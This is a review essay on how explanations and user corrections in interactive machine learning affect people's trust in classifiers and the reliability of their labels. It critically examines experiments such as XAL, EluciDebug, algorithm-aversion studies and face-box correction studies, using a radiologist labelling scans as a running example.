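A radiologist who labels scans for a new classifier must eventually decide whether it has learned enough to use. If the software selects scans by uncertainty sampling, the ones she labels are a poor guide, because she mostly sees cases where the model is close to guessing. A classifier that is right on 80% of ordinary scans can then look hardly better than chance. An explanation could help because it shows something about what the model has learned, not just whether it got one scan right.

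### Watching a model learn a rule

In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, the published version of their paper on CAIPI, Teso and Kersting (2019) gave a questionnaire to 17 undergraduates from an introductory course on deep learning. The students read the correct rule, which was that a three-by-three-pixel image is positive if both its top corners are white. They then watched a model learn from an annotator who knew the rule. In each of five rounds, they saw an image, the model's prediction and the annotator's label. The model was wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two.

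Each student watched three sessions with the same images, predictions and labels. One had no explanations. In another, highlights marked the two pixels that mattered most to the model, and from the fourth round these were the two top corners. In the remaining session, the highlights never settled on the corners. The table gives the share of students who answered "yes" after each session, with the number of students in brackets:

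| Question | No explanations | Highlights reach the right rule | Highlights never reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system learn to classify correctly? | 65% (11) | 76% (13) | 29% (5) |
| Did it learn the correct rule? | 35% (6) | 65% (11) | 12% (2) |
| Would you like to test it on ten more images? | 82% (14) | 71% (12) | 41% (7) |

In the two sessions with highlights, belief in the correct rule rose when the model seemed to have learned it and fell when it hadn't, as calibration requires. If explanations simply made any model more convincing, belief would have risen in both. The result in the first row also makes sense, because a model with the wrong rule can be right on two images and fail on the next.

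The sample is so small that the rise from 35% to 65% amounts to five students. In an exact test on these counts, the two kinds of highlights differ significantly regardless of which students gave which answers, but neither differs significantly from no explanation. The study is therefore decent evidence that people can tell a good explanation from a bad one, but weak evidence that either kind is better than none.

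The test was also easy, because the students knew the whole rule and only had to check whether two particular pixels lit up. A radiologist has no such complete rule for pneumonia. And the students watched someone else teach the model rather than teaching it themselves.

### Trust in a weak model and a better one

In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai and colleagues (2020) had people teach the models. They analysed results from 36 crowd workers, who used census data to judge whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. Each worker taught two models, in random order, with 20 cases per model, and the software retrained the model after every answer. The weaker model started with two labelled examples, and its accuracy rose from 50–55% to about 65% over the session. The stronger one had already been trained on about 200 examples and was about 80% accurate.

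Each of the three groups had 12 people. One group saw only the person's details, the second also saw the model's prediction, and the third saw the prediction with an explanation. For the explanation, the software multiplied the person's value for each feature by the model's weight and showed the five largest results in a bar chart. An extra bar showed the "base chance", the model's starting point before it uses any feature.

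Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they would trust the model in use. Those who saw no predictions gave both models about 3. Those who saw explanations gave the weak model 2.4 and the better one 3.0, and this difference between the groups was significant. Predictions without explanations had no such effect. The explanations therefore lowered trust in the weak model and left trust in the better one about the same.

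In this experiment, the bad early explanations from a barely trained model were the ones that helped people judge it. This complicates Teso and Kersting's suggestion, in the early version of their paper, to hold explanations back for the first few rounds because they can be arbitrarily bad and may confuse the teacher.

Ghai and colleagues describe the result as trust calibration, which fits the direction of the result. But no point on a five-point scale corresponds to 80% accuracy, so a rating of 3.0 could still be too high or too low.

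Participants who saw the explanations also reported a higher mental workload (about 3.1 out of 5, compared with 2.2 for those who saw only the details) and lower satisfaction (about 3.3, compared with 4.2). The extra workload appeared only among people with some knowledge of AI, and the lower satisfaction only among those who said they didn't much enjoy effortful thinking. With 12 people in a group, these subgroups contain only a handful each, so I would treat both subgroup findings as hypotheses to test.

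### When an explanation becomes an anchor

Seeing the model's reasons also drew people towards its answers. These are the results for the better model:

| What people saw | Labels that matched the model's prediction | Labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Details only | 48% | 54% |
| Prediction | 56% | 59% |
| Prediction and explanation | 60% | 55% |

People who saw explanations agreed with the model most often but were no more accurate than people in the other groups. Accuracy was low in every group because uncertainty sampling had selected hard cases, on which the model's predictions were unreliable.

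The effect depended on how well people knew the task, which Ghai and colleagues measured by their scores on 20 practice cases. Compared with a prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation helped high scorers label more accurately, but it made low scorers less accurate and more likely to accept wrong predictions. The researchers had expected explanations to help the less knowledgeable most. A likely reason they didn't is that people need to know roughly how well marriage predicts income before they can object that the model gives it too much weight. This is encouraging for domain experts, although the high scorers were only crowd workers who did well on the practice cases.

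The anchoring did not measurably harm the models, but the experiment could hardly have detected any harm, because twenty more labels changed the better model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points in every group.

Participants also rated each explanation, and gave lower ratings when the prediction was wrong, so the software could use the ratings as information about a case. But among predictions that participants had accepted, the ratings did not distinguish right from wrong, so they could not help identify the mistakes people had agreed with.

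### Changing the words behind a prediction

EluciDebug, the email sorter from the first section, lets users change the model's reasons directly. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes how it explains its predictions about whether a message is about hockey or baseball. A word cloud shows the evidence in the message, with each word's colour showing which topic it favours and its size showing how strongly. Below the cloud, a bar chart compares the number of messages in each folder, because the model treats the topic with more messages as more likely before it considers the words.

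A separate chart lists every word the model uses, with one bar per topic. Users can add or remove words, or drag a bar up or down. Arrows show how each change affects the predictions, and an undo button reverses the change.

Dragging a bar works by adding imaginary examples. The model estimates how common a word is within a topic as

(virtual count + real count) / (all virtual counts + all real counts).

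The virtual count is normally 1, which stops an unseen word from getting a probability of zero. Suppose the model uses ten words, which appear 40 times in the hockey messages and 40 times in the baseball messages. "Goalie" appears three times in hockey and never in baseball. With a virtual count of 1 added for each word, its probability is (3 + 1)/(40 + 10), or 0.08, for hockey and (0 + 1)/(40 + 10), or 0.02, for baseball, so each "goalie" in a new message multiplies the odds of hockey by 4. If a user drags the hockey bar up until the virtual count for "goalie" is 11, its hockey probability becomes 14/60, or 0.23, and each "goalie" multiplies the odds by nearly 12. As the user labels more messages, the software scales up the virtual count so that the new data don't dilute her change.

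In the experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to make the classifier's predictions as accurate as possible, starting from ten labelled messages. Forty used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version without explanations in which they could only label messages. On a later test of how the classifier worked, the EluciDebug group scored 15.8 out of 24, 52% higher than the other group's 10.4.

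Most of that difference came from words with no obvious link to either topic, on which the groups scored 6.8 and 2.8 out of 8. However, only the EluciDebug group had a chart of important words during the test, so the score partly measures whether people could read the chart. Neither group understood the role of folder size (1.8 and 0.6 out of 8), even though EluciDebug had displayed it beside every prediction. Some census participants had the same difficulty with the base chance. One complained that "literally all of the information" pointed to a high income, when the base chance had outweighed that information.

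The results for correcting the model were mixed:

| | EluciDebug | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Gain in F1 per action | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Final F1, limited set of words | 85 | 77 |
| Final F1, all words in the labelled messages | 87 | 94 |

Kulesza and colleagues report that users corrected EluciDebug up to twice as efficiently, which is true per action. But both groups had the same half hour, and people who could only label examples labelled far more of them. During the session, the label-only group's classifier was limited to ten automatically selected words. When the researchers later let both groups' models use every word, the label-only group's model did better. Control over words is most useful when there are few examples to label.

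The study reports neither trust nor estimates of the classifier's accuracy, so although people understood the model better, we can't tell whether they also judged it better. The study also can't separate the effect of seeing the model's words from that of changing them, because the EluciDebug group could do both.

### Feedback with and without explanations

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) separated the two in *No Explainability without Accountability*. They ran two online experiments on hockey and baseball emails, recruiting 180 crowd workers for each and analysing data from 178 and 180 of them. One experiment used a weak model, trained on 16 emails and 76.5% accurate, and the other used a strong model, trained on 200 emails and 94.4% accurate.

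Each experiment had six groups of about 30 people, and everyone reviewed 20 emails with the model's predictions. Half of the participants also saw the three most influential words highlighted. Depending on their group, participants gave no feedback, corrected or confirmed each label, or named three useful words per email. The software did not apply the feedback during the session, so the experiments measured how people react to giving feedback, not how they react to an improved model.

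The researchers applied the feedback afterwards. Using the words people named raised the weak model's accuracy to 86.2%, and using their labels raised it to 83.6%, but whether people had seen explanations made a difference of less than 0.2 points. In this task, the improvement came from letting people name words rather than from showing them the model's words. The same may be true of EluciDebug.

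Explanations had a much larger effect on trust. The table gives the share of each group who at least slightly agreed that they would trust the model:

| Feedback | Weak model, no explanation | Weak model, explanation | Strong model, no explanation | Strong model, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 30% | 90% | 73% |
| Labels | 73% | 38% | 70% | 77% |
| Words | 77% | 45% | 63% | 83% |

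With the weak model, explanations lowered trust and raised frustration, while feedback did the opposite. Among people who saw explanations but couldn't give feedback, 73% expected to find the model frustrating, compared with 23% of those who gave feedback by naming words and saw no explanations. Smith-Renner and colleagues found no significant interaction between explanations and feedback, although they emphasise how frustrating explanations are without a chance to respond. The group with explanations and no feedback was the most frustrated because it had both disadvantages. Some of the dislike of explanations may also come from the display, which could highlight a word that pointed to the other sport.

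With the strong model, frustration was low in every group. Trust fell from 90% to 63% when the software asked people to name words without showing them an explanation. They may have wondered why a model that seemed to work needed so much help. This drop in trust was the only difference between two groups that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Across the two experiments, people were better at telling the strong model, which was wrong on a twentieth of emails, from the weak one, which was wrong on a quarter, when they saw explanations. Without explanations, people who corrected labels were 3 points less likely to trust the strong model than the weak one, and people who named words were 14 points less likely. With explanations, the two groups were 39 and 38 points more likely to trust the strong model.

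Smith-Renner and colleagues did not make this comparison, and they recruited separately for each experiment, so it is less reliable than a comparison within one experiment. But the gaps are large and consistent with the census study. Compared with people who gave no feedback, people who named words rated the weak model as less accurate but trusted it more. They had been told that the software would use their words later, so some of their trust may have been in the model's next version.

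Many participants expected the model to improve even when they had given it nothing to learn from. In the weak-model experiment, 47% of those who had given no feedback thought the model would do better on new emails, compared with 76% of those who named words and 59% of those who corrected labels. When shown an email that the model had misclassified, 53% of the no-feedback group predicted that the model would now classify it correctly, and only 13% of the group explained that it had nothing to learn from. One participant in the other experiment wrote that the machine "gains consciousness". Explanations did not significantly change these expectations in either experiment, so a hospital would have to tell its radiologists whether and when a classifier learns from their feedback.

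### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Suppose our radiologist inspects the heatmaps for 50 scans and finds nothing wrong. How much this should reassure her depends on how likely she would have been to notice a shortcut, which she can't learn from the inspection itself. Say that one classifier in five relies on a shortcut, and that sound classifiers never look suspicious. If the shortcut is a metal token that she would notice 80% of the time, a clean inspection lowers the chance of a shortcut from 20% to about 5%. If it is the overall sharpness of the image, which she would notice only 10% of the time, the chance only falls to about 18%.

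An expert can miss a model's shortcut for several reasons. A heatmap can't single out properties such as the sharpness of an image or the size of a rat follicle. A shortcut may also rank too low to be shown, since the email experiments highlighted only three words and the census chart showed only five features. Even if the explanation shows the shortcut, the expert may not recognize it as a fault, as happened with the clinicians Jabbour and colleagues tested.

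People also tend to criticise what an explanation shows them rather than what it omits. The census participants left 258 comments on the explanations, most commonly asking for a different weight on a feature (81 comments). Only one participant asked the model to consider a feature that the chart had left out. But several people questioned the model's use of gender or marital status without being prompted. Explanations can therefore expose a fault that nobody was looking for, at least when the fault involves a named feature that the user has an opinion about. EluciDebug's full list of words makes such faults easier to find, but the list is practical only because the model starts with ten words, and an X-ray has no comparable list.

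None of these four studies tested whether people could find a shortcut they had no reason to suspect. Smith-Renner and colleagues removed the sender lines from their emails so that the model couldn't learn from the addresses, which was sensible for their purposes but also removed the kind of shortcut a user would need to discover. The students in the questionnaire detected a wrong rule, but only after reading the right one. The participants were students, local residents and crowd workers, not specialists working in their own field. Furby and colleagues tested clinicians, but without a comparison group.

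A direct test would give radiologists two classifiers that were equally accurate on familiar scans, one of which relied on a shortcut. Half of the radiologists would see heatmaps, none would be told about the shortcut, and all would choose which classifier to use at a new hospital. If those who saw heatmaps chose the classifier without the shortcut no more often than the others did, the heatmaps would not have helped them judge the classifiers, even if they felt they understood the classifiers better.

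## Does correcting a model raise or lower trust in it?

Once the radiologist has reported the metal token, she has helped change the classifier she uses. This could plausibly either raise or lower her trust in it.

One prediction comes from research on procedural justice, the study of how fair people find the way a decision is made. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, summarise two such studies. Korsgaard and colleagues (1995) found that team members trusted their leader more when the leader considered their input, and were more confident that the team had decided correctly. Van den Bos and colleagues (1996) found that people trusted a decision procedure more, and thought it fairer, when they could have a say in it. In both studies, giving input lowered trust if the decision-makers then ignored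 it. If people react to software in the same way, a radiologist should trust a classifier more if her hospital retrains it on her corrections, and less if her corrections are never used.

The other prediction is that correcting the classifier lowers the radiologist's trust in it, even if the hospital uses every correction, because wrong answers take her longer to handle than right ones. Suppose she reviews 30 scans, of which the classifier gets six wrong, and she needs three seconds to confirm a right answer and 12 to correct a wrong one. She then spends 72 seconds on the 24 right answers and another 72 on the six wrong ones. The errors make up a fifth of the scans but take half her time, so she may remember them better and think the classifier is less accurate than it is.

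### Adjusting a model's forecasts

The best-known evidence for a rise comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who had earlier found that people abandon a forecasting model after seeing it make mistakes. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, published in 2018, they tested whether people would use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. Lay participants forecast how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, as a percentile, from nine facts about each student. They learned that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before making any forecasts, they chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. The groups differed in how far they could change the model's forecasts if they chose it:

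| Participants | Permitted changes | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | None | 32% |
| University laboratory | All 20 forecasts, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| University laboratory | Any 10 forecasts, by any amount | 73% |
| Online workers | None | 47% |
| Online workers | All 20 forecasts, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Online workers | All 20 forecasts, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
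| Online workers | All 20 forecasts, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

The laboratory experiment had 288 participants, including a group that could use the model's forecasts freely and so had no choice to make. The online experiment had 816.

The last row is the most informative. An adjustable model will attract some people who distrust it, because they can replace the answers they dislike. But participants who could change forecasts by only two percentiles had almost the same choice as the group that could change nothing, since the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They still chose the model far more often. In the adjustable groups, participants who chose the model also changed its forecasts by less than the limit allowed, by an average of 5.0 percentiles when the limit was 10 and 1.3 when it was 2, which suggests they wanted some control, but not much.

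However, these two experiments don't show that correcting a model raises trust in it. Participants chose whether to use the model before they had changed anything, so the prospect of control drew them to it, rather than the experience of correcting it. Their changes also overrode the model's outputs without correcting the model itself. Finally, the choice measured reliance rather than trust, and when participants later rated their confidence in the model, the researchers found no interesting differences between the groups.

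A third experiment is more relevant here because it measured people's views after they had used the model. Half of the 818 online workers had to accept the model's first ten forecasts unchanged. The rest could change them, either by up to 10 percentiles or freely. Everyone then learned their average error and chose a method for ten more forecasts. Of those who had been able to make changes, 30% chose to use the model's forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been required to accept the first ten. Those who had been able to make changes were also more satisfied with the process and had more confidence in the model relative to themselves.

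This is evidence that intervening can improve people's opinion of a model, even after they learn that it errs. But the difference may have another cause. Participants who had to accept the model's forecasts made none of their own, so they never found out how badly they would have done. The researchers point out that this may have left them with a higher opinion of their own judgement.

People want control over forecasts made by other people as well as by models. In a supplementary experiment, letting people change forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share who would use the model's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who would use another person's from 21% to 41%.

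### Later tests of adjustable models

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the comparison with 280 online participants who predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. The model was off by about 80 bikes on average. 51.1% of participants chose the model when they couldn't change its predictions, and 73.9% chose it when they could change them by up to 50 bikes. Some participants also saw charts of how the model used each factor, but this made no significant difference to their choice (63.9% chose the model with charts and 60.2% without). Bohlen and colleagues suggest that the charts took effort to understand, while the benefit of being able to change a prediction was obvious.

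Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, only partly reproduced the effect of adjusting outputs. They also tested letting people influence how the model was trained, which is closer to correcting it. Choosing the training algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but choosing its input factors did not. This is discouraging for domain experts, who are more likely to have opinions about the inputs than about the algorithm. Our radiologist, for example, knows that the token is irrelevant but has no reason to prefer one training algorithm to another.

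Letting people adjust a model's recommendations can make them more willing to use it but make their decisions less accurate. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) had 292 online participants choose between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. Being able to monitor and adjust the recommendations increased the preference for the algorithm by 7 percentage points. But participants were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, and the final decisions became less accurate overall.

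### Correcting boxes around faces

In all of these forecasting tasks, people changed an answer without knowing whether it was wrong. In a 2020 experiment, Honeycutt and colleagues studied people correcting errors they could see. In it, 153 crowd workers reviewed 90 photographs on which a system had supposedly drawn a box around every human face. The researchers had drawn the boxes by hand. In every condition, 18 photographs contained an error, either a box around something else or a face without a box.

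About half of the participants deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. They were told that the system would learn from their corrections after each round of 30 photographs, and they waited 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated. The others only marked each result as right or wrong, and were told that their answers would go to the researchers. In both groups, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for some participants, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest. Participants estimated its accuracy after every round and rated their trust at the end.

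People who corrected boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, and this effect did not detectably depend on whether the system had improved. The researchers had expected correcting to raise trust if the system improved and lower it otherwise, as the procedural-justice studies would suggest.

Correcting accounted for 4.9% of the variation in trust and 3.5% of the variation in how far people's accuracy estimates were from the truth. The difference in trust was about 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect. A randomly chosen person who had corrected boxes would be less trusting than a randomly chosen person from the other half about 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

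People noticed when the system changed. Whether its accuracy rose, stayed the same or fell accounted for about 40% of the variation in their ratings of how much it had improved or worsened. Among those who corrected boxes, people who saw the system improve were more convinced that it was using their input than people who saw no change. Yet trust did not detectably differ between people who saw the system improve, stay the same or get worse. This counts against the idea that trust depends on whether a system responds to corrections. The evidence is limited because each of the six groups had only about 25 people, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

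Honeycutt and colleagues proposed the memorability account only after seeing these results. Participants may have remembered their disagreements with the system better because disagreeing meant editing the picture, while agreeing took little effort. The paper also mentions that people may have found the editing a nuisance. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it didn't test what participants remembered. Having people redraw the correct boxes as well could help separate them. If the errors had stood out because they took more work, estimates of accuracy should recover. If people disliked the work itself, their opinion of the system should fall further.

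### Three more experiments

In the 2020 experiment, only the people who corrected boxes expected the system to learn, so their lower trust could have come from disappointment as well as from the correcting itself. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan tried to separate these two causes in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026). In the first of three new experiments, 107 crowd workers reviewed the photographs with faces. Some corrected boxes and others only marked results as right or wrong. Within each group, some read that the system would learn from their feedback and others read that it would not. The system's accuracy was always 80%.

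The other two experiments used short passages from history and computer-science textbooks. A simple classifier guessed the subject of each passage and showed the five words that contributed most to its guess. It was right on 80% of the 45 passages. One group reviewed the guesses for "quality control". A second group corrected the guesses and rated the words, and a third did the same and also replaced words they thought were poor evidence. The second and third groups were told that the classifier would learn from their feedback. The first text experiment had 144 crowd workers, who all saw the passages in the same order. The second had 94 computer-science students and varied the order of the three rounds.

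| | Faces | Text, fixed order | Text, varied order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of correcting on trust | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Effect of correcting on estimated accuracy | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Estimated accuracy from first to last round | Fell | Rose | Rose |
| True accuracy | Constant | Constant | Constant |

In Honeycutt and colleagues' new experiment, which used faces, correcting the system had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy, and the system never improved. They write in the abstract that correcting lowered both when there was an objectively right answer, whether or not the system improved, but this describes the 2020 experiment. They make a similar claim about the new experiment in the introduction, but the experiment's tests don't support it.

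The effect on estimated accuracy was close to significant. The paper reports a p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if correcting had no effect) of 0.050, but the published test statistic corresponds to about 0.057, and the usual threshold is 0.05. Correcting had a significant effect only on how people thought the system had changed over the session. People who corrected boxes thought it had changed for the worse, compared with those who only judged the results. This result only just passed the threshold, and one marginal result among several tested outcomes is weak evidence.

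The experiment is also not an independent replication, because it reused the 2020 study's data for two of its four groups. One of these groups corrected boxes and expected the system to learn, and the other did neither. If the effect of correcting depended on whether people expected the system to learn, the researchers couldn't have distinguished this from a difference between the earlier and later participants.

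Whether people expected the system to learn had no significant effect on any measure. Participants may not have fully believed what they were told, so this is only weak evidence that using or ignoring feedback matters less for machines than for human leaders. Those who read that the system was learning gave an average rating of 4.71 out of 7, just above the midpoint, to the statement that it used their feedback correctly. The other groups never expected the system to respond, so they were not ignored in the sense of the procedural-justice studies. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Stumpf and colleagues as evidence that people who give feedback and see no meaningful change can become more frustrated than if they had never been able to give it. A radiologist whose hospital collects corrections but never retrains the model would be in that position.

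In the text experiments, people in every group thought the classifier had become more accurate, even the group that had no reason to expect any learning, so correcting it can't be the cause. The impression was much weaker when the order of the rounds varied. The round then accounted for 4.5% of the variation in estimated accuracy, compared with 16.6% when the order was fixed. The particular order used in the first text experiment may have produced some of the apparent improvement there, although the two experiments also had different participants.

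### Objective and subjective corrections

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference between faces and text to how subjective the corrections are. The location of a face is a matter of fact, so correcting a box means fixing a faulty system's mistake. Choosing the five words that best show a passage is about history is partly a matter of opinion, so changing the system's choices may feel more like teaching it to think as you do. They cite a 2015 study by Parra and Brusilovsky of software that recommends academic papers, in which people who could adjust how it weighted its sources of recommendations found the same recommendations more relevant.

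The idea is plausible, but the three experiments are a poor test of it. None of them varied subjectivity while keeping the task the same, as the researchers acknowledge. Participants in the face experiment reviewed 90 pictures in about 11 minutes on average, while those in the two text experiments reviewed 45 passages in about 19 and 24 minutes. Only the text system explained its answers, and people may judge an error more kindly when they can see what led to it. Errors were also harder to spot in text than in pictures. Any of these differences could have changed how people reacted to correcting the system.

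There may also be no difference to explain. In the 2026 tests, correcting the model had no significant effect on trust in either kind of task. The evidence for a difference comes mainly from the 2020 result and the marginal finding about perceived change.

A non-significant result doesn't prove that correcting had no effect, especially in experiments of this size. Suppose that correcting lowers trust by 0.45 standard deviations, as in 2020. If the groups were equal in size and compared two at a time, the experiment with faces would detect the effect about 64% of the time, the first text experiment about 59%, and the second about 41%. There is about a one in four chance that both text experiments would miss it. The text experiments are therefore some evidence against an effect as large as the one in 2020, but they can't rule one out, and they provide very little evidence about smaller effects.

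The account also does not fit the forecasting experiments well. Honeycutt and colleagues group these with the subjective cases, even though a student's rank on a maths test and the number of bicycles rented in an hour are both facts. A better distinction may be whether people can see that the system is wrong when they correct it. Someone who deletes a box around a tree has seen the system make a mistake, whereas someone who lowers a forecast from 60 to 55 is only guessing that it was too high.

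The email experiments by Smith-Renner and colleagues fit neither version well, because people who corrected the weak model's labels trusted it more than those who did not, and the labels were objective and easy to check.

The radiologist can't always see a model's error, even when the question has a right answer. A heatmap that highlights a metal token is obviously wrong, like a box around a tree. But when the classifier labels a faint patch as pneumonia, she may not know whether the label is right until the patient has had more tests. If visible errors are what lower trust, correcting the heatmap should lower her trust more than correcting the label, even though both corrections are about facts.

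### What the participants actually changed

The evidence for a rise and the evidence for a fall come from very different situations:

| | Adjusting forecasts | Correcting face boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Could people see which outputs were wrong? | No | Yes |
| Did they have to make changes? | No | Yes, whenever the system was wrong |
| What did the comparison group do? | Accepted or rejected the model as it was | Marked each result as right or wrong |
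| Main evidence | How many people chose the model | Trust ratings and estimates of accuracy |
| Did the model learn from the changes? | No | No, although some people believed it did |

The two findings can both be true because the measures differ. A radiologist might rate a classifier lower after correcting it and still prefer it to one she can't correct. None of the participants in the experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues had to act on the system's output, so we can't tell whether their lower trust in 2020 would have led them to rely on it less. The trust score averaged their ratings of three statements: that the system performed reliably, that its outputs were as good as a highly competent person's, and that it was easy to follow what it did. The first two are close to judgements of accuracy, so it isn't surprising that trust and estimated accuracy fell together.

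The simulated updates are a more serious limitation. In the 2020 experiment, some people saw the system improve, but the improvement was unrelated to their corrections. Suppose our radiologist marks the token as irrelevant, and the classifier then gives the next healthy patient with a token a low score for pneumonia. She has seen it stop making the mistake she reported. Nobody in the experiments with faces or text had that experience, and it is the one most likely to restore trust after a visible error.

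Honeycutt and colleagues had a good reason to simulate the updates. If people correct a real model and it improves, their trust could rise because they took part or because the model got better. Researchers could separate these effects by working with pairs of radiologists. One member of each pair would correct a real classifier, and the other would see the same scans and the same successive versions without correcting anything. Since both would see the same errors and improvements, an average difference in trust between the correctors and the observers would come from the correcting. Recording which of the final version's answers each radiologist accepted would also show whether correcting the model affected reliance and whether it made reliance more appropriate.

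## How reliable are experts' corrections?

Training pushes a model towards whatever label the radiologist enters, whether or not the patient has pneumonia. She may misread the scan, or read it reasonably but differently from an equally skilled colleague. She may accept a wrong label because the software suggested it and it looked plausible. Or her change may fix the model's output on one scan but make the model worse on others.

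### When two experts give different labels

Researchers often measure agreement between two people with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures how much two people agree when they label the same examples. It is 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce, and 1 if they always agree. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), two graduate students in clinical medicine sorted 500 examples of a language model's medical reasoning into three types of failure, without seeing each other's answers or the labels that software had already assigned. Their kappa was 0.61. If they used the three types equally often, they agreed on about 74% of the examples. If each example has only one right label, at least one student was wrong on each of the other 26%, so their average error rate was at least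 13%. The researchers deliberately included extra borderline cases, so the students would probably disagree less on ordinary ones.

The effect of such errors depends on whether they follow a pattern. The same researchers randomly swapped 37% of the labels between the two types that the students most often confused. Accuracy at telling those types apart fell from 66.3% to 60.7% (guessing would give 50%). Random errors push a model in different directions and partly cancel out. But if an expert always settles doubtful cases the same way, the model can learn that habit.

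Unclear instructions can also cause disagreement. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, agreement was too low for the researchers to consider either human or machine labels reliable enough to train a classifier. They also struggled to judge the labels because, without a rationale from the annotator, they didn't know which part of a sentence the annotator had focused on. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on training language models, recommends screening draft instructions against a checklist before experts see them, because the same weaknesses recur across fields.

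### Correcting boxes around blurred faces

Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, compared people's corrections with known right answers. Across two experiments, 713 online participants viewed blurred photographs, each with one face and a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found it. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it somewhere else. The classifier was fictitious and never learned from their feedback.

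Feedback accuracy was the share of the face that the participant's final box covered. Agreement was the share of the model's box that it covered. These are the averages, with the second experiment's figures taken from its second session:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback accuracy, easy images | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Feedback accuracy, difficult images | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Agreement when the model's box was right | 0.80 | 0.84 |
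| Agreement when the model's box was wrong | 0.18 | 0.31 |

Some of the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the face, so even perfect corrections would have had an agreement of about 0.13 with the wrong boxes in the first experiment and 0.19 in the second. Participants clearly rejected most of the wrong boxes.

Participants' feedback was satisfactory only on the easy images, though Pesenti and colleagues call it generally satisfactory. Based on the mix of boxes they used, the model's boxes covered an average of 65% of the face in the first experiment and 68% in the second. On difficult images, participants' boxes covered 62% and 66%. Participants did not improve those boxes overall because they moved some correct boxes off the face as well as fixing wrong ones. A hospital that trained a model on corrections like these would benefit mostly or only from the easy cases.

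The experiments mainly tested for order effects, meaning changes in people's feedback that depend on when they see the model's errors. In the first experiment, the model was right on 60% of the images for every group, but its errors came mostly early, mostly late or evenly throughout. On difficult images with wrong boxes, agreement with the model was 0.19 among people who had seen most of the errors early, compared with 0.24 in the other two groups, so the early-error group seem to have become slightly more sceptical. Overall feedback accuracy was nearly identical across the groups (0.75 to 0.76), as were ratings of trust and perceived accuracy (3.06 to 3.13 out of 7).

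In the second experiment, the model was right on 40%, 60% or 80% of the images in the first session, depending on the group. All participants then waited five seconds for a supposed update and reviewed the same second set of images. Agreement in that session did not differ significantly between the groups (0.61 to 0.63). The researchers suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. This might happen less readily with experts who know a model well, such as a radiologist who has used a classifier for a year.

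The participants were not domain experts, although almost everyone is good at recognising faces. Their mistakes probably came from the blur and the time limit, not from a lack of knowledge. Specialists judging ambiguous images under time pressure could make similar mistakes, but the experiments didn't test this.

### What clinicians catch and what they leave unmarked

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) asked 18 people with clinical training to label hospital notes. Four had graduated from medical school, and the rest were third- or fourth-year medical students. The participants marked every medical term and matched each one to an entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. This is difficult because a term like "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student.

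In the first stage, participants marked the terms themselves, and for some of them the software then listed ten possible labels. Participants searched the vocabulary only 17% of the time when the list contained the right label, but more than 80% of the time when the software had failed to find it. The researchers also removed some right labels that the software would normally have listed. Participants then searched 73% of the time, and they marked and correctly labelled 53% of these terms, compared with 76% in the other groups. They seem to have judged the list partly by how easy the term looked, so they were most likely to be misled when the software failed on a term it usually got right.

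In the second stage, most participants received notes in which the software had already marked and labelled many of the terms. They accepted over 99% of the suggestions that were entirely right. Here is what happened with the others:

| Fault in the suggestions | What participants did |
|---|---|
| Right term, wrong label | The median participant accepted 17% |
| Marked text that was not a proper term | Participants kept 33% on average |
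| Term left unmarked by the software | The median participant marked 58%, compared with 74% without suggestions |

Acceptance of wrong labels ranged from 8% to 58%. For example, ten people accepted the label "persistence", defined as mental perseverance, for a patient with a persistent cough. Acceptance wasn't related to how well people had done in the first stage, so a hospital can't assume that its most skilled annotator is also its most sceptical. Flags that marked some labels as low-confidence made no noticeable difference.

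The unmarked terms matter most for training because the model doesn't yet know them. Only three people worked without suggestions in the second stage, so the gap between 58% and 74% is uncertain. But each person's results show the same pattern. Compared with similar terms in the first stage, the share that people marked fell by an average of 12% among those who received suggestions and rose by 4% among those who didn't. Those who received suggestions nevertheless believed the suggestions had made the remaining terms easier to find.

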